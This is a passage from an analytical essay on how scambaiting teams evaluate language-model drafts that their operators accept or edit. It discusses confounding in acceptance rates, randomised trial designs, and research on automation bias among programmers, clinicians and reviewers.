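How quickly the team reports a disclosed address also matters. When the researchers asked one scammer for a wallet address several times, he gave a different one each time and said each was valid for 30 minutes. A weekly report of such addresses would mostly list ones he had stopped giving out, and asking him again would raise the count of addresses without exposing a new fraudster. Some addresses lasted longer. One Ethereum address appeared nine times in the data, and one wallet had received thousands of payments. Each disclosure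 record should include the time of the message and the time of the report, so that the team can tell whether it reported the address quickly enough to be useful.

### Time wasted

Apate, the bot company, reports time as its main result. The total given in Gulf News is 17 years, or about 8.9 million minutes, so the 2.5 million conversations averaged less than four minutes each.

According to Infobae, the company's founder said that conversations usually last more than two hours, which gives a very different impression. If all 2.5 million had lasted two hours, they would have taken up 570 years. *Australia dùng AI giả làm nạn nhân để chống lừa đảo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, is easier to reconcile with the total because it says that only some conversations lasted that long.

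The same report says that bots for one customer, the telecommunications company TPG, handled about 600,000 calls in six weeks and wasted more than 500 days of callers' time, or roughly 1.2 minutes per call. As with the recordings of Lenny, this average probably combines a few very long calls with many in which the caller hung up almost at once. The median call length and the share of calls longer than ten minutes would show whether it does.

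Even an accurate total of call time does not measure the harm the calls prevented. Apate estimates that the TPG calls averted losses of about $13 million, or around $22 per call. That estimate depends on what the callers would otherwise have done. A fraudster kept on the line for an hour cannot call anyone else, unless his own bot is handling the conversation. As such bots become common, time wasted will be a weaker measure than the number of accounts exposed.

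Apate also cites outcomes beyond the conversation. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *专门陪骗子聊天的 AI 公司 Apate 拿下近千万美元融资* reports a company executive's statements that scam losses reported by Commonwealth Bank, a customer, fell by 76 percent and that another bank disrupted 22 scam campaigns with the help of Apate's bots. Banks care most about these results. But a large bank usually takes several measures against fraud at once, and the article gives no figure for a comparable bank without the bots, so the fall in losses doesn't show whether Apate's conversations worked, let alone which of its replies were good.

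### Is a human reply the standard to beat?

Operators who rewrite a draft usually make it more like what they would have written themselves. This improves the outcome only if their own replies would have worked better than the draft, and an experiment on romance scams suggests those replies might not have.

Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an autonomous language model, but the volunteers believed that both were people. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 percent of them, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. The volunteers also reported trusting the model more.

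The size of the gap is uncertain, since it comes from about ten people compared with four and the researchers give no significance test. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. The roles were also the reverse of those in scambaiting. The volunteers were ordinary people with no secret to guard, while a fraudster is looking for reasons to distrust Margaret.

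Still, the experiment measured what people did after reading the messages, and the human partners' replies did not set an upper limit on success. The replies of a scambaiting team's operators may not set one either. If an operator rejects a draft because she would have put it differently, the acceptance rate falls, but her version may be no more likely to get the account number.

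## Testing whether acceptance predicts success

An operator's decisions to accept or edit drafts could indicate which conversations will succeed, even if her edits rarely lead to an account number. Siadati and colleagues found that operators left 51.5 percent of drafts unedited in conversations that exposed an account, compared with 33.2 percent in those that did not. They conclude that a conversation is far more likely to succeed when operators trust the drafts enough to send them unchanged.

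The 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It comes from only 134 successful conversations and about 260 unsuccessful ones, but even if decisions in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

We also have good reason to expect a link between acceptance and success. Experienced operators notice when a fraudster turns curt or repeats a question, and they can tell when a draft overlooks this. If operators predict fraudsters' reactions well, successful conversations should contain more unchanged drafts.

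How closely acceptance must track success depends on what a team uses it for. Acceptance only needs to correlate with success, whatever the reason, if the team is deciding which conversations deserve attention. To choose between two prompts, the team needs to know that the one with the higher acceptance rate will also expose more accounts. The published figures are at best evidence for the first use.

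### The smallest edits account for the gap

The table below groups the drafts by how much operators changed them. The last column is based on the assumption, inferred from the published edit sizes, that about 47 percent of the drafts came from successful conversations.

| Change to the draft | Share of drafts in successful conversations | Share of drafts in unsuccessful conversations | Chance that such a draft came from a successful conversation |
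|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 33.2% | 58% |
| Up to 5 characters | 22.7% | 46.9% | 30% |
| More than 5 characters | 25.8% | 19.9% | 54% |

The drafts that operators changed most appeared in successful conversations almost as often as the unchanged ones. If acceptance showed how well a draft suited the fraudster, the most heavily changed drafts should have had the worst record. Siadati and colleagues also report that edits of more than 50 characters were more common in successful conversations, and suggest that operators adapt drafts more creatively when the stakes are high. Only the drafts with tiny edits came mostly from failed conversations, and changes as small as a corrected comma seem unlikely to drive a fraudster away.

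A team that counted drafts with edits of up to five characters as accepted would get the opposite result, with lower acceptance in successful conversations (74.2 percent) than in unsuccessful ones (80.1 percent).

The gap in acceptance between successful and unsuccessful conversations may not exist. The acceptance rate calculated from edit sizes is 27 points below the reported 69 percent, possibly because of line breaks and trailing spaces. If those 27 points come evenly from the drafts with tiny edits, operators accepted 69 percent of drafts in both kinds of conversation. Anyone with the message log could check this in an afternoon.

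### Other explanations for the link

If the gap is real, it may arise because operators accept more drafts when a conversation is going well and change more when it is difficult, as Siadati and colleagues suggest. Acceptance would then be a result of the conversation's progress. An operator whose fraudster is readily explaining how to pay has little reason to change a phrase such as "prompt response".

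The fraudster's eagerness may also explain both why operators accept the drafts and why the conversation succeeds. A fraudster who is eager for the fee asks simple questions, which the model can answer easily, and would probably have named an account whatever the quality of the drafts. Fraudsters in successful conversations replied after a median of 2.4 hours, compared with 6.9 hours in unsuccessful ones. Good drafts may have encouraged some of them to reply faster, but others were probably more eager from the start.

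Long conversations add to the problem because they contribute more drafts. Successful conversations were more than three times as long as unsuccessful ones, so a few talkative fraudsters can dominate the acceptance rate for successes. Averaging the acceptance rates of individual conversations would give every fraudster equal weight.

Late drafts are also more formulaic than early ones. Requests for account details repeat the same phrases across many threads, and an operator who has approved a phrase a hundred times will probably approve it again. Conversations that reach this stage are already closer to success. The 51.5 percent also includes drafts written after the disclosure, which cannot have helped to obtain the account.

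### An example in which editing changes nothing

In an invented set of 400 conversations, each has one reviewed draft, so conversation length doesn't affect the results. Half of the fraudsters are eager and half are wary. Eager fraudsters reveal an account 40 percent of the time and wary ones 10 percent of the time, whether or not the operator edits the draft.

| Fraudsters | Drafts accepted | Successes | Drafts edited | Successes |
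|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 eager | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| 200 wary | 80 | 8 (10%) | 120 | 12 (10%) |
| All 400 | 240 | 72 (30%) | 160 | 28 (17.5%) |

Accepted drafts in the example seem to succeed far more often, but only because two-thirds of them went to eager fraudsters, compared with a quarter of the edited ones. Siadati and colleagues instead report acceptance rates for successful and unsuccessful conversations. Calculated that way, the example gives 72 percent acceptance in successful conversations and 56 percent in unsuccessful ones. This 16-point gap is close to the published 18, although no edit in the example affected any fraudster.

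The same mixture can also hide a benefit from editing. If editing raised the success rate by five points in both groups, edited drafts would succeed 22.5 percent of the time, still below the 30 percent for accepted drafts. A manager who looked only at the totals might tell operators to stop editing, and the operation would then expose fewer accounts.

### The reply that nobody sent

When Margaret's operator replaced "Thank you for your prompt response" with "Oh good, I thought I'd missed it", the fraudster answered the edited version, so nobody can know how he would have answered the draft. If she had accepted the draft, there would be no edited version to compare it with. Logging more conversations doesn't solve this, because each message still has only one outcome.

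A random choice between the two versions does help. It cannot reveal what this particular fraudster would have done, but it creates two groups of similar fraudsters, one of which receives the drafts that operators wanted to change. The test could work like this:

1. The operator reviews the draft as usual and writes her own version.
2. She records whether the original would also be safe to send. If it would not, her version goes out and the message is not part of the test.
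3. If both are safe, the software chooses one at random and shows it in the thread, so that later replies fit what the fraudster actually read.
4. The team follows every conversation for 28 days and compares the two groups.

If the operators' versions do better than the unedited drafts, their rejections reflect real knowledge about fraudsters. If both do equally well, the edits in the test were mostly a matter of taste. Operators have to send some drafts they think are clumsy, because excluding those would limit the test to the edits that matter least.

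One message rarely decides a conversation, so the effect of a single edit on disclosure is hard to detect. If an edit raised the disclosure rate from 32 to 33 percent, the team would need about 34,000 test messages in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It would be more practical to measure whether the fraudster answers the message. Detecting a rise in answers from 80 to 85 percent takes about 900 messages per group. With one test message per conversation, that would still take five months at the pace of the 34 editing days, and a fraudster who answers may never name an account.

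### Randomising whole conversations

The team can instead randomly assign each conversation to one of two rules. Operators edit freely under the first rule, while under the second they can stop unsafe drafts but must send the rest unchanged. The five-month deployment included both arrangements, but without random assignment.

This design measures the combined effect of all the edits in a conversation, which is probably larger than the effect of one, and it uses disclosures as the outcome. It does not identify which edits helped. The number of answered conversations needed in each group is

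*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two disclosure rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The times below assume the same pace as in the editing weeks and leave out the final 28 days of observation.

| Disclosure rate rises from 32% to | Answered conversations per group | Time to collect both groups |
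|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,900 | 22 months |
| 37% | 1,400 | 8 months |
| 42% | 360 | 9 weeks |
| 47% | 160 | 4 weeks |

A rise from 32 to 37 percent would mean five more exposed accounts for every hundred fraudsters who answer, which most operations would welcome. But a test would need more answered conversations in each group to detect this rise than the 1,285 in the entire deployment.

Neither design shows whether a team can choose its prompts by their acceptance rates. To test this, the software would have to assign conversations at random among several prompts, and the team would check whether the prompts with higher acceptance also exposed more accounts. Two prompts are too few, because the more accepted one would have an even chance of being the more successful one even if acceptance and success were unrelated. Testing six prompts with 1,400 answered conversations each would take about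 two years. Several operations could share the work if they counted acceptance and disclosures the same way.

### Making do with existing records

A team that cannot run a trial can still improve on the raw comparison by dropping every draft written after the disclosure, then comparing accepted and edited drafts at the same stage, in the same kind of scam and with fraudsters who had been answering at about the same speed. It should group drafts using only what happened before each one, because a fraudster's later replies may depend on the message he received.

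This helps only as far as the log records what made the conversation easy. In the invented example, separating eager fraudsters from wary ones removes the false difference, but no real log has a field for eagerness. Suppose the log records reply speed instead, and 80 percent of the eager fraudsters and 20 percent of the wary ones reply quickly. Among quick repliers, accepted drafts then succeed 37 percent of the time and edited ones 27 percent. Among slow repliers, the figures are 20 and 12 percent. The false difference shrinks from 12.5 points to 10 among quick repliers and 8 among slow ones, but it doesn't disappear.

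Operators also notice things that are hard to record, such as a change in a fraudster's tone. Operators with better judgement base more of their decisions on this unrecorded information, so an adjusted comparison is less reliable for isolating the effect of editing.

### Programmers who accepted code

Nobody appears to have run these trials on fraudsters, but other fields have measured both acceptance and results. *AIDev* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a study by Ziegler and colleagues, which found that how often programmers accepted code suggestions predicted their perceived productivity better than coarse measures of output did. Both acceptance and perceived productivity reflect the programmers' own opinions.

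An experiment with an objective outcome gave a less favorable result. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers solve coding tasks for 35 minutes, either alone or with one of several models. Those working alone averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |
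| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |

Programmers accepted fewer suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model than from the smaller one and rated it less helpful. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Programmers still worked faster with the larger model, though the times combine those who saw suggestions in the editor with others who used a chat window to ask questions of models from the same family.

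Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, so chance could explain both the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models and the 64 seconds saved. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, so acceptance was of some use. No model significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how to test whether acceptance predicts results.

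Mozannar and colleagues also suggest checking whether accepted code is still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, since programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. By this measure, the two models that saved time did better than the one that did not. A scambaiting team cannot take back a sent email, but it could count how often operators later have to explain away something in a message they accepted.

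People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomly allowed or forbade developers to use AI on 246 tasks. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs and took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20 percent faster.

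Newer tools probably do save time. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for developers from the first study and by 4 percent for new ones, although both estimates are compatible with no change. METR expects the true savings to be larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

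Scambaiting operators could distort a trial in the same way. An operator who thinks her edits work better might keep a promising fraudster out of the trial, or call a clumsy draft unsafe so that her own version goes out. The software should therefore enrol every conversation as soon as the fraudster answers. The team should also check whether some operators call far more drafts unsafe than others.

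### Clinicians who used drafts

Hospitals have compared the use of drafts with the time clinicians spend on replies. In a five-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in 2023, 162 clinicians could start their replies to patients from a model's draft. When a draft was available, they used it 20 percent of the time on average. The average time per reply was 12 seconds longer than in the five weeks before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

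The clinicians' average workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Fewer than half of them answered both surveys, and the study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Still, a draft may spare someone the effort of starting from a blank page, even if it doesn't save any time.

Draft use was more closely related to enthusiasm for the tool than to time saved. Primary care pharmacists used 44 percent of their drafts and were the most eager to recommend the tool, but they took 54 seconds longer per reply than before. Primary care nurses used 11 percent and were the least eager to recommend it, but they took 28 seconds less. With only eight pharmacists and four nurses, these time differences may be due to chance. The later Dutch hospital study found no clear time savings either.

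### Replies to hate speech

The drafts in these hospitals and coding experiments did not have to persuade an adversary. Trials of counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts) are closer to scambaiting because the recipient is hostile to the message's purpose. But the replies are public and the recipients have no account details to hide, so we can learn little from these trials about how often a fraudster will disclose such information.

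Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X to one of five groups. One group got no reply. The other four received either a standard message or one that a language model had tailored to their post, and each message either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of such posts. The researchers checked by hand that every reply had an appropriate tone. In a separate survey, 500 people recognised a warning as readily when the model wrote it as when a human did.

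The tailored replies passed both checks but did not work better than the standard ones. Users who got no reply wrote an average of nine hateful posts over the next two weeks. Those who got the standard warning wrote about one fewer, and those who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more than the standard-warning group. Tailored appeals to empathy also led to more toxic language than standard appeals did, according to an automated score.

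These differences were barely statistically significant, and with so many comparisons, one or two could be due to chance. But none of the significant ones favoured the tailored replies. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have realised that a machine had written to them, a risk scambaiters also face.

People who only read such replies can judge them differently. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) asked about 4,800 crowd workers how likely replies were to persuade the author of a toxic comment. One version tailored to the conversation and the author's earlier comments scored higher than a generic reply. Four of the six tailored versions scored lower, and the raters agreed with one another very little.

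Cima and colleagues stress that they measured how persuasive people found the replies, not whether anyone changed their behaviour. The two studies used different models to answer comments on different platforms, so they do not directly contradict each other. A direct test would collect people's ratings of the replies before sending them to the users who wrote the hateful posts.

#### When the review itself distorts the comparison

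The closest match to a scambaiter's review is a study from Poland, *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik et al., 2023). It used GPT-4 to draft replies to hateful posts about Ukrainian refugees, and a person had 45 minutes to approve or reject each one. Reviewers approved 68 percent of the 1,282 drafts and rejected 406. They rejected 238 of those because the original post was not hateful. Excluding those, they approved 84 percent.

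The approved replies had mixed effects. Among original posts that gained at least ten further views, likes per view were 23 percent lower when the bot had replied. Among posts that gained at least a hundred views, the reduction was 8 percent and could have been due to chance. There was no clear effect when the hateful post was a reply to somebody else. The bot's replies also led other people to write more replies, which could be good or bad depending on what they wrote.

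Even the 23 percent reduction may be partly due to the review. Reviewers removed posts that were not hateful from both groups, but they rejected another 168 drafts for problems such as irrelevant or invented content. Those rejections removed the corresponding posts from the group that received replies, while similar posts stayed in the comparison group. The model often went off topic when a post contained a video, an image or a link. If such posts tend to attract more likes per view, removing them from one group would make the replies look effective even if they had no effect.

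A scambaiting trial would have the same problem if it dropped every conversation in which an operator refused a draft, because this would remove the difficult fraudsters from only one group. The team should count each conversation in the group the software assigned it to, even if the operator refused a draft or ended the conversation.

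## Why operators accept bad drafts and change good ones

An acceptance rate reflects the quality of the drafts only if operators send the good ones and stop or fix the bad ones. The best direct test of whether people do this is a medical study that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Medical Economics describes it in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

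- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each of the four errors in the AI drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Even so, 90 percent said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

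Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An acceptance rate would count those doctors as rejecting a bad draft, even though the patient would still have received the bad advice.

The 65 percent is not an estimate of how many faults scambaiters miss, because the doctors worked under different conditions. Unlike fraudsters, patients want a correct answer and may write back if the reply makes no sense. Doctors can also check a draft against medical knowledge, while scambaiters have no textbook on what makes a fraudster suspicious. The simulation may also have encouraged doctors to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used drafts and nearly always had to edit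 them. But scambaiters also have to look for occasional errors in fluent text that is usually fine, and the study shows that experts with good intentions can miss them.

### Trusting a draft that is usually right

People who rely too heavily on a machine can follow its wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem it didn't point out, which is an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses these terms in its summary of research on automation bias. The doctors who passed on the old vaccination advice made an error of commission, while those who did not address the child's symptoms made an error of omission.

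Suppose the model has Margaret say that she has already paid the fee, when she has not. The operator can spot this error by comparing the draft with the thread. If the draft instead ignores the fraudster's question about which bank she uses, every sentence in it may be fine, so the operator has to go back to the fraudster's message to notice the omission.

Carelessness only partly explains why operators accept bad drafts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance on machines by how people divide their attention. An operator with ten open threads will give most of her attention to the fraudster who is getting angry and only glance at a smooth draft in a quiet thread.

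Long runs of good drafts probably make this worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. Operators reviewed 81 drafts a day in the weeks of editing that Siadati and colleagues studied. At that rate, if the model made one mistake per hundred drafts, an operator would see less than one faulty draft a day on average. A more accurate model would give her even less practice at finding mistakes.

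A short run of good suggestions doesn't seem to make people worse at judging later ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how well people judged the next seven. But three suggestions are few compared with months of reviewing, so the result is weak evidence about fatigue.

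Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than workers who viewed AI favourably, but they also changed more figures that were right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A scambaiting team therefore has to measure it among its own operators.

### The effort of making a correction

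Accepting a draft takes one click, while fixing it means typing. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of the workers in their study to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers missed more errors but also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others.

Making drafts harder to edit can discourage necessary edits as well as needless ones. For a scambaiter this usually does more harm than good, because a needless edit takes a few seconds and a missed fault may end the conversation.

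Reason codes have the same weakness. Operators have to give a reason only when they edit a draft, so a tired operator can avoid the menu by sending the draft unchanged. Choosing a reason should take no more than one click, and the software should sometimes prompt for a reason when an operator accepts a draft too.

### When operators are in a hurry

In an experiment from July 2022, people accepted fewer suggested replies when they were hurried. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, asked 346 employees of two German companies to answer twelve emails, either by choosing one of three short suggested replies or by writing their own. Some participants saw suggestions written by employees, others saw suggestions written by software, and a third group saw the software's suggestions but had only a few seconds per email. Wenker then measured the tone of the replies on a scale from −1 (very negative)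 to 1 (very positive).

| Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Average tone of suggestions | Average tone of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by employees | 92.1% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Written by software | 87.4% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Written by software, with a time limit | 83.0% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The time limit reduced acceptance mainly when the suggestions fitted badly. For an email that asked two questions, acceptance fell from 69.6 to 54.0 percent. Hurried participants accepted good suggestions about as often as the others did. According to Wenker, people who are short of time type their own answer instead of puzzling over a mediocre suggestion.

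The replies nevertheless became more positive under the time limit. Wenker interprets this as a sign that the suggestions had more influence, which is possible. But the hurried replies were also more positive than the average suggestion, so people in a hurry may just have chosen the most agreeable option.

Some participants typed out a suggestion word for word instead of clicking it, apparently to feel more in control. Software would record these suggestions as rejected if it counted clicks, but as accepted if it compared texts.

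These were one-line office replies, so the percentages don't transfer to scambaiting. But if a team's acceptance rate drops during a busy week, its operators may be replacing the clumsy drafts quickly and sending the plausible ones without reading the thread, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careful.

### Editing around the model's words

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. An operator who starts from a draft tends to keep its structure, even if she would have written something different from scratch.

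In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write some texts alone and to edit a language model's drafts of others. The tasks were ones where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Software then compared the styles. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to what the same person had written alone. Participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited texts as equally representative of their style as the ones they had written themselves.

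The software may have measured features that people don't care about, and it compared texts written for different tasks. However, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) similarly found that human editors improved AI-written scientific abstracts without removing their overall differences from human writing.

Margaret's operator could therefore delete "Thank you for your prompt response" and believe the rest sounds like a retired school secretary, because the worst phrase is gone. A reader who had never seen the draft might still find the message oddly tidy.

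Editing did not obviously make the messages more varied in the five-month deployment either. Siadati and colleagues measured the share of two-word phrases in each message that were new to the archive. It averaged 12.2 percent in the weeks with editing and 17.4 percent in the weeks without. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because new phrases become rarer as an archive grows, so the share would have fallen anyway if the editing weeks came later.

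### Changing drafts that were fine

Operators also edit drafts that have nothing wrong with them. Some of Baumler and colleagues' participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". Those edits made sense in that experiment because participants were trying to sound like themselves. But a scambaiter playing Margaret is supposed to sound like her, and she might well say "cozy".

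Experience can increase this kind of editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors revised abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Those with doctorates made substantially more edits to the AI-written ones. The paper tentatively suggests that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text. A senior operator may therefore have a low acceptance rate because she notices problems that others miss, or because she has firmer opinions about prose.

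It is hard to prove that an operator changed a draft to make it feel like her own, because she will sincerely say that her version reads better. One test is to show her an old thread in which the "draft" is a reply she wrote herself months ago. Nothing is sent, and she should have agreed beforehand to take part in such tests. If she edits her own replies about as often as the model's, many of her edits probably come from habit or mood.

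### What sounds natural to whom

An operator can read a draft carefully, resist its wording and still misjudge it, because a reply that sounds natural to her may sound suspicious to the fraudster. He has read many replies from real victims, while she has mostly read replies from language models and other scambaiters, so her idea of how a victim writes may be wrong.

Fraudsters also set tests that an operator may not recognise. Spokoyny and colleagues found conversations containing "alaye", a codeword that Nigerian scammers use to identify one another and avoid wasting time on fellow fraudsters. The model replied that it didn't know the word, which was probably the right answer, since a real victim wouldn't know it either. An operator who looked the word up and used it in the reply would have made the message worse.

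Other tests look like small talk. A fraudster may ask what the victim is having for breakfast to see whether she lives where she claims. In early trials, the model would say "good morning" when it was evening for the persona. The team fixed this by adding local times to the model's instructions. The greeting looks fine to an operator who doesn't check the persona's local time.

Repeated phrasing is even harder to notice when an operator is looking at only one thread. The model's request for "the bank account details where I should send" the fee looks polite each time, but a gang that shares its inbox might notice three supposed victims using the same odd sentence.

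Rewriting a message by hand doesn't guarantee that it will seem human. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which health professionals judged whether GPT or a doctor had written each of 20 replies to patients. They identified the GPT replies correctly 73 percent of the time, but the doctors' replies only 50 percent of the time. Fraudsters may be better or worse at this, but they too could mistake an operator's own writing for a machine's.

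### How missed faults affect the acceptance rate

In a hypothetical month, a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. Operators accept 660 of the 900 sound drafts and 40 of the 100 faulty ones, so the acceptance rate is 70 percent. The table compares these decisions with what other operators might do with the same drafts.

| Operators | Sound drafts accepted | Faulty drafts accepted | Acceptance rate |
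|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 660 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 70% |
| Catch every fault | 660 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 66% |
| Catch no faults and edit more sound drafts | 600 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 70% |

If the operators caught every fault, the acceptance rate would fall by only four points, while the number of faulty messages sent would drop from 40 to zero. A manager watching the rate might think the model had got slightly worse. Operators who catch no faults can also have the same 70 percent acceptance rate as operators who catch most of them, if those who catch none change more of the sound drafts.

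Beck and colleagues separate these two habits. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that they reject:

undercorrection = faulty drafts accepted ÷ all faulty drafts

overcorrection = sound drafts not accepted ÷ all sound drafts

For the operators in the first row, undercorrection is 40 percent and overcorrection is about 27 percent. Their edits may have improved some of the 240 sound drafts they changed, so that 27 percent is not necessarily all wasted work. The larger problem is that neither formula can be used without knowing which drafts were faulty.

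### Checks and what they cost

Several checks can give operators that knowledge or make them read more carefully. The times below are for an operation that handles 81 drafts a day, assuming an operator needs 40 seconds to review a draft, 90 seconds to write a reply and 22 seconds to explain a decision.

| Check | Amount per day | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 2 drafts | About 1 minute |
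| Writing a reply before seeing the draft | 4 drafts | 6 minutes |
| Flagging very short review times | All drafts | None |
| Delayed second review | 6 accepted drafts | 4 minutes |
| Written reasons | 8 drafts | 3 minutes |

#### Planted faults

A planted fault is a draft with a known error that the software puts in the queue to see whether the operator catches it. The software might change the fee in a real draft from $450 to $400, or have Margaret mention her husband after she has said she is a widow. If the operator presses send, the software blocks the message, points out the error and restores the original draft. The block should be built into both the text box and the mail server, because a single failure would send a fraudster a deliberately faulty message. The acceptance rate should exclude planted faults.

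Planted faults make it possible to estimate how many real faults operators sent. In the invented month, operators caught 60 real faults. If they also caught 60 percent of the planted ones, there were probably about 100 real faults in total (60 ÷ 0.6), of which they sent about 40. With 100 planted faults, the 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the number sent could be from 26 to 59. Planting 100 faults at two a day takes 50 days.

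Planting faults in drafts works only if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. A team that plants only wrong amounts will overestimate how well its operators catch faults.

Staff may also object. Wenker wanted to study complacency directly, but the works councils, which represent employees in German companies, refused questions that might relate to personal performance. Operators should know that the queue contains planted faults, but not which drafts contain them. This will probably make them more careful, so the catch rate may be higher than it was before the check began.

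#### Writing the reply first

For a random sample of messages, the software can hide the draft until the operator has written her own reply. She then sees both and decides which to send. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it.

The team can compare the operator's decisions on drafts she sees after writing her own reply with her usual decisions. If she normally accepts 70 percent of drafts but only 50 percent in these cases, anchoring or automation bias may explain some of the gap. But she may also prefer her own reply because she put effort into it. Comparing how often she notices faults would be better, and the team could do this by planting faults in some of the drafts. Operators are likely to resent the extra typing, so the sample should be small.

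#### Review times

The log already records how long the operator spent on each draft. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the average message from the defending side in the five-month deployment takes about 6 seconds to read, and the average fraudster's message takes about 26. An operator who accepts a typical draft after two seconds can't have read it properly. If she accepts it after ten seconds, she may have read the draft but not the fraudster's message, unless she had seen the thread earlier.

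A long review doesn't prove that the operator was careful. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a suggestion whether they judged it correctly or not. Slower workers were more accurate in statistical models that adjusted for age and other characteristics, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. A team can use short times to find drafts that nobody read, but it should not use long ones to rank its operators. If it announces a minimum time, some operators will wait until it has passed.

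#### Delayed second review

The software can show a sample of accepted drafts again a few weeks later, in the same way as for double review. The delay gives the original operator time to forget her decisions, so she can review her own work. If she rejects drafts that she accepted late on a Friday, fatigue is a likely reason.

The check comes too late to stop a message, and it finds few faults for the time it takes. In the invented month, 40 of the 700 accepted drafts were faulty, so a sample of 100 would include about six. An operator who again caught 60 percent of the faulty drafts would find three or four. She would also miss any kind of fault she has never learned to recognise, so a colleague should review some of the sample.

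#### Asking for written reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, September 2026) tested the effect of written reasons in an experiment with students in a data science course at a US university. The students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers had deliberately made four of the suggestions bad. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and the other three recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion or proposed an unsuitable structure.

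The main comparison covered 129 students. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons made students much less likely to accept bad suggestions, and it did not make them reject more of the sound ones. The five-point rise for sound suggestions could easily be due to chance. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help on its own. Of the students who could accept the whole list at once, 32 percent did so, and about the same share of those who had to click on each suggestion accepted them all.

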